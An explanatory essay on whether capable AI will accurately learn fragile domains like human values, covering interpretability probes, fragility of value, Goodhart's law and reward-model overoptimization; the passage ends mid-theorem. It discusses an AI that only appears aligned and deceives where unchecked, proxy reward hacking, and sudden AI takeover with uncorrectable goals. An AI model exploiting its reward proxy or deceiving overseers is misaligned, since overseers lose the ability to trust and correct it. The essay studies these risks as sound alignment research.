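# Whether Advanced AI Will Learn Complex, Fragile Domains: Human Values, Technical Design and Agency

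## The question and what it means for an AI to have learned a domain

Some subjects are hard to learn because they contain a great deal of detail and because a small error in a model of them can ruin a prediction or a plan. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, disagree about whether sufficiently capable systems will learn such subjects accurately. The cases they discuss most are human psychology and values, technical design, and the nature of agency. On one view, a system that learns to predict the world well must learn these subjects in the process. On another, it may rely on shortcuts, or on concepts that no human shares.

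The disagreement matters because developers can aim an AI only at something it can represent. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* illustrates this with a machine that maximizes the number of paperclips in the world. Its goal refers to paperclips, so its model of the world has to include them. The same holds for goals such as "what people value" or "accepting correction from the people in charge", although it is much harder to tell whether the model includes the right thing. If advanced systems learn to represent human values accurately in ordinary training, developers will have a representation to aim the AI at. Otherwise, they would have to build it in themselves, and according to the essay nobody has a clear idea how to do that.

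### Looking inside a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers instead of hand-written rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard account, in which simple processing units called neurons are arranged in layers, and each connection between them has a strength called a weight. Input enters at the first layer, and each layer combines what it receives and passes the result on. When the output is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers of a language model begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word or piece of a word across a very large body of text. They then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The network forms concepts during training because they help with the task, not because anyone writes them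 in by hand. In an image model, for example, the first layers may learn to detect edges, and deeper layers may learn to combine edges into faces.

The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, change with each input. A mid-sized language model of a few years ago produces 768 activations at each layer for each piece of text, and these can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. The further the point lies along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A concept has a simple embedding if a short description, such as a single neuron or a single direction, is enough to pick it out.

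Researchers find out what activations contain by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations. They run the model on many inputs whose property they already know (such as whether a sentence is in the past tense), record the activations, train the probe on them, and test it on new inputs. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum *w·h + b* of the activations *h*. In an intervention, researchers change the activations during a computation and observe the effect on the output. One common form is activation steering, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes as adding chosen vectors to the activations to strengthen or suppress a tendency.

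The best-known worked example uses Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip each other's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves. It learned to predict legal moves, even in branches of the game it had not seen. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the network was therefore not simply recalling memorized games. A probe recovered the whole board from the network's activations. Li and colleagues then intervened by editing the activations until the probe reported a board that differed in one tile, and the network's predictions switched to moves that were legal on the edited board.

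Their probe was nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a flexible probe might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the model. Nanda and colleagues answered much of this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that a linear probe works if each square is coded as *mine* or *yours* instead of black or white. If they had looked only for black and white, they would have concluded that the board had no simple embedding. They could also edit the model's representation of the board using *x′ = x + αp*, where *x* is the activations at a layer, *p* is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and *α* is the strength of the edit.

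### Three domains where small errors matter

The domain of human psychology and values includes what people believe, feel and want, and what they would endorse on reflection. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes, and who at first reaches to the left for an object on the right. An observer who knew exactly what this person wanted and how people move their arms, but didn't know about the glasses, would predict the opposite direction because of that one missing fact.

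Technical design covers machines, software, drugs, trajectories and whatever else has to work once somebody builds it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained networks to continue the path of a planet around a sun. They supplied 50 positions and let the network generate the next 50, with each prediction serving as input for the one after. The first errors were small. They compounded quickly, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. (Adding a moderate amount of noise to the training data, so that the network got practice in recovering from slips, helped a great deal. How much a small error costs depends partly on the learner.)

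Agency concerns what it is for a system to have goals, which goals it has, and what it would be for it to accept correction. For example, alignment researcher John Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* contrasts a system that does what humans want with one that only appears to. The two may behave alike where people check the results, so an observer who confuses them will predict well until the checking stops. If the second system designs its own successor, Wentworth expects the successor to be even better at deceiving people.

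### Four grades of learning

Someone who claims that an AI has learned human values, or orbital mechanics, may mean any of four things:

1. *Prediction.* The system predicts the domain well.
2. *Simple embedding.* One can pick out the domain's key concepts in the system's internal activity with a short description, such as one direction.
3. *Accuracy out of distribution.* Those concepts go on matching the real thing in cases unlike the ones in training.
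4. *Control.* The concepts govern what the system does.

Wentworth uses a thought experiment to separate prediction from simple embedding. In it, a computer simulates every molecule of a human being and so predicts everything she will say and do, including every choice that shows her values. But the simulation contains only the positions and motions of molecules, with nothing labeled "values". An engineer who wanted to use her values as a target would still need a rule for working out what she cares about from those molecules, and the simulation doesn't supply one. Wentworth concludes that the hard part is pointing to the values, since any model with enough predictive power already contains them somewhere.

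The simulation would also predict correctly in circumstances unlike any on record, because physics works the same way in a war or on Mars. Her values would be just as difficult to locate, so better prediction, even in unfamiliar cases, does not guarantee a simple embedding.

Nobody can build such a simulation, and Wentworth does not claim that AI systems resemble one. Real systems cannot track every molecule, so they have to summarize. He notes that the same argument could be made about a forest and the concept "tree", yet networks trained only to predict still learn simple embeddings of trees. He attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, a summary that many kinds of learner are likely to find. The thought experiment does not settle whether human values are also natural abstractions, but it shows that a model that predicts people very well does not necessarily contain a usable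 concept of what they value.

A milder version of the gap appears in real trained networks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in unseen systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In one formula, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

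Liu and colleagues replied that the set-up was at fault. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to discover for itself which bins lie next to each other, and it did this poorly. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and noisy training data, clean concepts appeared, but which ones depended on how much of the past the network could see:

| Past positions visible | Linear probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) | Linear probe for the force (R²) |
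|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network with the longer view fits an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, and the one with the shorter view works with forces, as Newton did. The first network made better long-range predictions, so someone who wanted a precise representation of force and chose by predictive accuracy would have chosen the wrong network. This is a toy world with a single known law, and it does not establish what happens in large models with varied data. But it shows that two systems can both predict a domain well and differ in which of its concepts they represent cleanly.

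The ellipse is also an example of a concept that is easy to find but may fail out of distribution. A planet alone with its sun traces an ellipse, but it no longer does when another heavy body is nearby, even though the law of force still holds. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that works with forces would generalize to radically new situations, while one that fits ellipses would not. The analogous worry about values is that an AI could learn a concept of harm that agrees with human judgement on everything in the training text but goes wrong on a technology nobody has written about yet.

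Either control or accuracy can exist without the other. The person in prism glasses has a wrong representation of where the object is, but it still governs her arm. A con artist may have an accurate idea of what his victim wants without being at all motivated by it.

Baker and colleagues, who review what several sciences mean by "representation", make similar distinctions. An internal state may merely carry information, it may hold the information in a usable format, or the system may actually use the information. For example, the retina's output contains what is needed to identify an object, but the brain has to process it further before a simple decoder could do so. Philosophers dispute whether a state must also be capable of error to count as a representation. Harding (2023) requires this, while *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the definition doesn't need it.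 On either view, a system can have a mistaken concept of human values, so accuracy out of distribution needs a separate grade.

### Which evidence bears on which grade

Behavioural tests measure how well a system predicts. Researchers give it cases with known answers and count how often it is right, which they can do even when a company keeps the weights secret. But they cannot tell from the answers alone how the system works internally. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues, for example, that a model's sensitivity to a grammatical rule in carefully controlled sentences generally does not justify conclusions about how it represents the rule.

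For simple embeddings, the main evidence comes from probes, but a probe's score means little by itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that the meaning of a score such as 87.8 depends on what it is compared with. A probe can extract some information even from a network with random weights, and a flexible probe may also memorize its training examples. Hewitt and Liang therefore train the same probe again on randomized labels, which it can only memorize, and subtract that score from the real one. The difference tends to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones.

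A failed probe is also weak evidence, because the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for, as the black-and-white coding of the Othello board shows. This is a bigger problem for values than for board games. Wentworth doubts that anyone would recognize an embedding of human values on sight, since nobody knows what kind of mathematical object it would be.

Testing accuracy out of distribution requires cases chosen to differ from the training data. A high score on new examples from the same collection does not demonstrate it, either for a model or for a probe. Vafa and colleagues suggest another test, which gives a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and examines how it extrapolates. Both methods require the tester to know the right answer in the unfamiliar case. She can calculate the answer for planetary motion, but she may have nothing to check against for a moral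 question that no one has faced.

Only interventions directly test whether a representation controls a model's behavior. Probes can detect information that a model doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy arranged the training data so that a linguistic property could not help a model with its task, and probes could still recover the property from the activations. The early intervention studies that Belinkov reviews had mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. Elazar and colleagues erased properties that probes could easily read, and found that the model's performance did not necessarily drop much.

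One successful intervention also supports only limited conclusions. Steering has changed sentiment, truthfulness and the refusal of requests in language models, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls it a fragile tool whose effects depend heavily on the layer, the strength of the push and the kind of prompt. If steering along a direction changes behaviour on the prompts a researcher tried, that direction has some influence on those prompts, but the same concept might not govern what the system does in situations nobody tried. Testing this requires interventions on unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones, because it is a question about both control and accuracy out of distribution.

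## Complexity and fragility: how much accuracy is needed

Whether a nearly correct concept of human values is good enough for an AI to have depends on two claims that people often confuse. *Complexity of value* is the claim that no short set of rules captures what people care about. *Fragility of value* is the claim that a future matching a slightly wrong description of what people care about can be worthless to them. Neither claim implies the other. A telephone number is short, but one wrong digit makes it useless. A photograph takes millions of numbers to describe, yet losing a few of them makes no noticeable difference.

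### How long the description would be

The usual measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A very short program can print "01" a million times, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to be about as long as the list of results. In *Complexity of value*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines programmers who must fully specify an AI's goals in advance, with the AI unable to learn more from people afterwards. He claims that the goals would have to contain a great deal of information, and that an AI with a simple goal would not behave acceptably.

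Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, among them knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace and adventure. People have often tried to reduce such lists to a single item, usually happiness. A little more freedom tends to make a person a little happier, so a weak happiness-maximizer might well promote freedom. A powerful one would look for whatever yields the most happiness, and he expects it to end up producing many brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all.

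Patching the definition doesn't help much either. In his illustration, someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then, when corrected, a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. Each correction relies on a fact about what people want that the earlier corrections did not imply.

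Yudkowsky also uses a counting argument to support the claim that human values are complex. There are far fewer short strings than long ones, so almost none of the possible 1,000-byte strings can be compressed even to 990 bytes. But this applies to strings picked at random, and human values came from evolution and culture, which both produce regularities that could allow compression. Past failures to reduce human values to something simpler are better evidence. They make a one-page description unlikely, but they give little indication of whether the true length is closer to a thousand bytes or a billion.

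A subject can be learnable even if its description is long. Yudkowsky compares writing out worthwhile happiness by hand to writing a formal rule for recognizing pictures of cats, which he considers impossible. Neural networks learned to recognize cats from examples, without anyone writing such a rule.

Another reason he expects trouble with values in particular is that they may lack the simple core that learning about the world has, which is roughly "prefer simpler hypotheses, and prefer those that fit the evidence". He thinks this core is why brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could later discover general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that handles three kinds of moral problem well may still fail on a fourth. A partial answer is that what people value is itself a fact about the world, so training will correct a system that mispredicts their judgements, but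 only in cases that somebody has judged.

### The argument for fragility

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, sets the Pump to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He would have to specify that he wants her alive, unburned and not traumatized, and say whether he would give up the family dog to save her. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality, because nobody can tell in advance which values they will need to judge how the device achieves the outcome.

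In May 2024 he added a note that the essay is about what one has to get an AI to *want*, not about what a superintelligence could understand or predict. Some readers, such as Matthew Barnett, think GPT-4 already specifies human values well enough. The "entire morality" also means what people would endorse on reflection, which can differ from what they say they want.

Yudkowsky's later examples, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recounts in his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, each remove one item from a full set of human values. Without boredom, a mind might replay a single optimal experience for eternity. Without the wish for contact with reality, it might put everyone into machines that simulate love and discovery. Without any value placed on consciousness, it might build a thriving civilization in which nobody feels anything. A reference entry, also titled *Complexity of value*,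 compares such omissions to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might create none of the value, rather than the 95% one might have hoped for.

The whole argument needs four premises:

1. No short description captures what people value.
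2. Some small errors in a description remove nearly all the value from the future that fits it best.
3. Powerful AI will push the world very close to the best fit for whatever description it has.
4. Nobody will be able to correct the description once this is under way.

If all four hold, an AI's goal has to be almost exactly right from the start. Complexity contributes least to this conclusion, since it only explains why errors are likely. The rest of the dispute is about how much harm an error would do, how strongly any system will optimize, and whether people can intervene.

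### Small by what measure

Fragility is how much the outcome changes when the description of the goal changes slightly. A claim that value is fragile is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which changes count as slight and how the system uses the description to choose what to do. The change could be deleting a clause from a written goal or slightly altering the data from which a network learns its goal. A system that carries out the single highest-scoring plan will also respond to a mistake differently from one that picks at random among the top tenth of plans. Two people who agree completely about human values can still disagree about whether value is fragile, because one is imagining a lone maximizer with a fixed goal and the other is imagining many limited systems under supervision.

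The Outcome Pump shows how much the process matters. The chance of each future is proportional to its ordinary probability times the chance that the Pump lets it stand. Suppose that firefighters are 10,000 times as likely to bring the mother out as an explosion is. If the Pump only rejects futures in which she is still inside, it will nearly always produce firefighters. The explosion becomes more likely only if the Pump is set to favour greater distance so strongly that it is more than 10,000 times as likely to let the explosion stand. The wish is the same in both cases, so Yudkowsky's story depends on a setting that strong.

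*On the fragility of values* offers a toy model of the second premise. The true goal *U* is the minimum of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and *V* is the same goal with autonomy left out. Although *V* omits only one component, a machine that maximizes it has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so *U* will probably be zero as well, which is a terrible result.

The post concludes from this that *U* and *V* were never close, since they give very different scores to the same worlds. Suppose instead that the error is an extra term *W*, always between 0 and 1, added to *U*. A machine that maximizes *U + W* ends up at most one unit short of the best achievable *U*. More generally, if a learned score is never wrong by more than *ε* in any world, the world with the highest learned score has a true score at most 2*ε* below the best achievable. This is because the chosen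 world's learned score may be up to *ε* too high and the best world's up to *ε* too low. Errors in a goal are therefore tolerable if they are small in every world. The dangerous errors are large in some worlds, even though they are small on average or involve only a small change in wording.

The toy model's result also depends heavily on *U* being the minimum of its components. If *U* were the average of the hundred components, and each could reach its maximum without taking anything from the others, forgetting autonomy would lower *U* by at most 1%. Human values probably behave partly like a minimum and partly like an average. Most of the other items on Frankena's list seem to lose their point without consciousness, as they would if value were a minimum. The same claim about good reputation, which is also on the list, is much less plausible. Yudkowsky, as Carlsmith quotes him, claims only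 that there is more than one value whose loss alone would be fatal, and he grants that not every loss would be.

A reader's comment under *On the fragility of values* objects that something may be produced in large amounts even if nobody maximizes it, as carbon dioxide is in the modern economy. The reply is that most things nobody aims at do not get made; for example, industry mass-produces only a few of the molecules possible in nature. An AI might preserve human autonomy because it was useful for something else, but autonomy's survival would then depend on its staying useful.

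### How hard anything will optimize

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant that divides it into four forms:

- *Regressional.* The measure equals the goal plus noise, so whoever picks the highest measurement partly picks noise.
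- *Extremal.* The measure tracks the goal in the ordinary range and stops tracking it at extreme values.
- *Causal.* The measure and the goal go together without the measure influencing the goal, so pushing on the measure leaves the goal where it was.
- *Adversarial.* Someone with other aims knows about the measure and arranges for it to read high.

Carlsmith thinks the extremal form is the nearest thing to a formal argument for fragility. A slightly wrong goal may correlate well with the true one among the options people normally consider, but a very powerful optimizer searches a far larger space, where the correlation may fail. If it does, a top score on the wrong goal would carry no information about the true goal, and one should expect the result to be as worthless as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight and thinks its proponents would have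 to say a lot more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

He also points out that the argument applies to humans as well as machines. Some of his friends would be happy with an eternity of repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine, and by the standard of Yudkowsky's examples their values would wreck the future. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness, agree about most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who want to minimize suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. He cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and end up in different towns.

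Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the reply that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough, which he calls a convenient empirical hypothesis. He thinks a great many people would create something much better than a future full of paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values don't eliminate all value even under extreme optimization, and the general argument needs a condition that distinguishes them from the differences that do. That condition may be people's shared biology and upbringing, in which case his view of people may not offer the same reassurance about AI.

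A formal result supports the other side. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes work by Skalse and co-authors on "unhackable" pairs of reward functions, where raising the score on one never lowers the score on the other. Skalse and co-authors found that, apart from trivial cases, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order. So for almost any imperfect goal, there is some way to raise its score that lowers the score on the intended goal. The result does not establish how large the harm would be, or how much optimization it would take to cause it.

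### Learned goals and the chance to correct them

Carlsmith credits the AI researcher Katja Grace with noticing that Yudkowsky's examples of "slightly different" values are all of a very specific sort, the kind of slip a person makes when writing a list. Someone who describes a face in words may forget to mention nostrils. A network that has learned faces from photographs also makes mistakes, but the faces it generates normally have nostrils. Similarly, an AI that learned what a good life looks like from a huge number of examples would be unlikely to leave out consciousness altogether. This argument seems right, though limited, and it is a serious objection to treating the boredom example as typical of what machine learning would produce.

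But a network that generates faces produces *typical* ones, while an AI that pursues a goal looks for the option that scores *highest*, which is a very different test of the same knowledge. When researchers adjust an image to activate part of an image classifier as strongly as possible, without other constraints, they tend to get noise and odd high-frequency patterns that no person would recognize. This can happen even when the classifier does very well on ordinary photographs. Such images are rare, but an optimizer can find them because it searches for high scores.

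The face comparison can be partly defended. Developers could have an AI choose among plans that are both good and fairly ordinary, and they could keep training it on the failures they find. Richer data would also help, since a system that had touched and moved objects would be harder to fool with a picture. But failures would still be difficult to recognize, because checking a plan for reorganizing an economy is harder than seeing that a patch of noise isn't a cat. Two plans that are close together in a network's internal space may also be far apart by human standards, and nobody knows how to specify the measure of distance that matters for values.

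The ability to correct errors over time bears on the fourth premise. If an AI takes over the world suddenly with its goals fixed, its errors are permanent. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can retrain them, restrict their roles and build better ones, and the outcome depends on whether errors do damage faster than people repair them. Some companies and political movements already have aims that diverge from the general good, and law and social pressure keep most of them within bounds. A comment under *On the fragility of values* reverses the telephone analogy to make a similar point. Someone who has to memorize a twelve-digit number before writing it down will probably get it wrong, but he will probably get it right if he can write down each digit as he hears it and ask for corrections.

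Yudkowsky lists error recovery among the things that complex, fragile values require, and adds that a highly intelligent agent must itself want to keep the recovery mechanism. The disagreement about this premise is therefore mostly about corrigibility and the speed of AI progress, and hardly about human values.

### Two scores with the same average accuracy

A simple model can quantify the gap between typical and highest-scoring options. Suppose the true value *V* of a plan is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The AI sees only a learned score *S = V + E*, where *E* is an error unrelated to *V*, with a variance of 0.01. The correlation between *S* and *V* is about 0.995, which is very high. The AI examines a number of plans and carries out the one with the highest score.

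Suppose first that the error is also normal. The best of a million plans has a score of about 4.9. Its true value is on average 1/1.01 of that, or about 4.8, so the AI loses almost nothing by using the learned score.

Suppose instead that the error is 10 for one plan in 10,000 and 0 for all the others. The variance is practically the same (0.009999). Among a million plans, about 100 are scored ten points too high, and no accurately scored plan can make up that difference. The winner is therefore the best of those 100, with a score of about 12.5 and a true value of about 2.5. The table shows the winner's average true value for searches of different sizes.

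| Plans examined | True value of winner, normal error | True value of winner, rare large error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 30,000 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

With the rare error, a search of 30,000 plans does much worse than a search of 100. A developer could easily miss this, because a test of both scores on a thousand plans would have only about a 10% chance of including a flawed one. The scores would probably look equally good, and searching more plans would seem like a good idea.

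The recovery at the bottom of the right-hand column happens because the false bonus is never more than ten points. Once there are many flawed plans, the search chooses the best among them. Errors without such a ceiling can be worse. Suppose the probability of an error larger than *t* falls off like 1/*t*³ for large *t*. The largest error among *n* plans then grows roughly like the cube root of *n*, while the largest true value grows only like √(2 log *n*). In a large enough search, the winning plan is chosen entirely because of its error, and its expected true value falls back to 0, the average for a plan picked at random. This is the extremal outcome that Carlsmith describes, and it requires only an error distribution with a heavy tail, meaning one in which the probability of an error falls slowly as the size of the error grows.

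Both versions of the example assume that errors are unrelated to true value. If plans with large errors also tend to be harmful, the winning plan can be worse than average. In either case, average accuracy is not enough to determine whether a learned goal is fragile, because that depends on how large the errors get among the plans a search will reach.

### What happens to learned rewards under optimization

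Developers of language models already optimize against learned scores. They train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers the reward model rates highly. Gao and colleagues measured how this affects what the developers care about. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

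They applied two kinds of optimization. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so as to raise the proxy score. To express how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities to the same answers and grows as they diverge. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing from 1,000 answers costs about 6 units (called nats) and choosing from 60,000 costs about 10. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

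*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here *α* describes the initial gain and *β* the rate at which the proxy's flaws reduce that gain. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, where the gold score is *α*²/4*β*, so halving *β* doubles the peak score. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-*n* formula from data only up to *n* = 1,000, and then confirmed it at *n* = 60,000.

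Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly improved on chance. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring if more capable systems are expected to break their reward models automatically, but the comparison covers only two sizes, both small by present standards.

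Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of regressional Goodhart alone. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent normal noise, the expected gold score rises in a straight line with the proxy score, at a slope of Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)), which is 1/1.01 in the example above. Since the measured gold score fell instead, either the errors had some other distribution or another form of Goodhart's law was involved. The rare-error column shows that a different distribution is enough to produce a fall, but we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is correct.

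Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to these algorithms, using GPT-4's judgments of which answer is better in place of the gold score, and finds that it fits well. The formula's typical error is half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic curve in *d*. Part of the problem is that the models, especially the smaller ones, rely on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

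A common safeguard is to limit the KL divergence, so that the optimized model stays close to the original. How much protection this gives depends on the tail of the error. Suppose the original model produces answers with an error above *t* with probability *q*. Raising the share of such answers to a small fraction *δ* requires a divergence of at most about *δ* log(1/*q*) nats and adds at least roughly *δt* to the average score. If the tail is heavy, with *q* = 1/*t*², then setting *t* = 1,000,000 and *δ* = 0.001 raises the average score by about 1,000 with a divergence of about 0.02 nats, while 99.9% of the answers stay the same. The score becomes meaningless despite the small divergence, which Kwa and co-authors call "catastrophic Goodhart". This doesn't happen if *q* shrinks exponentially with *t* or faster, because each further increase in the error then requires a proportionate increase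 in divergence.

Aouad and colleagues ask how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of human feedback. They treat an AI's possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. A given prompt makes a fraction *p* of these answers relevant, and the developers have *M* comparisons between pairs of answers. For any method that stays within a KL budget *K*, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most about

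*σ*√(2 min{*K*, log(*pM*)}).

The bound combines two limits. A model within *K* nats of one built without information about the rewards can gain at most *σ*√(2*K*), however good its information. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. The data carry no information about any other answers to the prompt, so the developers can do no better than pick the best of those 2*pM*. Some constructed cases come within a constant factor of the bound.

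On this account, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks optimizing the proxy's mistakes. More data raises the ceiling only slowly, from about 3.7*σ* with 1,000 relevant comparisons to about 5.3*σ* with a million. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

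Their bound limits how much good a learned reward can do, but not how much harm a badly fitted one can do, and it assumes that true rewards follow a normal distribution. On harm, they cite a 2026 paper by Marklund and co-authors, who use a similar model and find that an agent optimizing for consequences over a very large space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability. The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues are also limited because their gold standard is itself a trained network. They can measure how a proxy departs from another model, but cannot detect mistakes about human preferences that both models share.

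## Whether competence requires an accurate model of the world

A nearly correct concept can fail badly under heavy optimization, so it matters how accurate the concepts of capable systems will be. One argument for expecting great accuracy is that an agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) has to anticipate a great deal about its environment to succeed at many different tasks, so it must contain an accurate model of that environment, whatever its design. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model because a machine that keeps looking and reacting can behave intelligently without an internal description of its surroundings.

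"World model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) reports that people use it for predictive models, learned simulators and systems that generate observations and actions together. Here it means an estimate of how likely each change in the environment is after each action. The Othello network's representation of the board is not a world model in this sense, because it describes the current position but doesn't predict how a move would change it.

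### The good-regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is the best-known early attempt to prove the claim in its title. Their regulator observes the state of a system and picks a response, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A regulator counts as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) explains that the best regulators gain nothing by varying their response to the same state, so the simplest of them follow a rule that gives each state one fixed response. Conant and Ashby call that rule a model of the system.

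This is a very weak notion of a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) points out that the rule may give the same response to every state, so a heater stuck on "off" could qualify. A commenter on Wentworth's post objects that a predictable outcome need not be a good one. For example, a pilot who crashes every flight produces predictable outcomes. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that the definition covers even systems that use no internal model, and that the theorem is therefore no evidence that agents need one.

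Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) add in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their replacement theorem describes how an observer can interpret a successful agent, which is much weaker than claiming that the agent contains a model.

### Adapting to a changed environment

Two more recent theorems use a stronger notion of a model. The first is about agents that keep performing well when their environment changes. Suppose an AI diagnoses a disease from fever. The two go together in its training data, but the correlation alone does not show which causes the other. If many patients then start taking a drug that lowers fever, fewer people will have the disease if fever causes it, but just as many will if the disease causes the fever. An AI that diagnoses well after this change and others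 like it must have learned the direction of causation.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a formal version of this. An agent's *regret* is the gap between its expected score and the best achievable one. Suppose an agent has zero regret under a very large set of changes, each of which alters a variable without reference to the other variables, and under random mixtures of these changes. Then one can reconstruct from its decisions the causal links and probabilities of everything that influences its score, except in finely tuned cases where a variable makes no difference to the expected score. The proof varies the mixture to find the point where the agent's decision switches, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal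 links may be missing.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as when it classifies an image, and that the agent knows which change has occurred. Ceriscioli and Mohan removed the first assumption in 2025. A bigger limitation is that the theorem applies only to agents that cope with changes to every relevant variable. An agent that copes only with the changes it encountered in training could still rely on a correlation that some other change would break.

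### Reading a model off an agent's choices

A 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns an agent given new goals in an unchanged environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent has at least two actions. After action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with a fixed probability *P*. The agent always sees the current state, and every state is reachable from every other.

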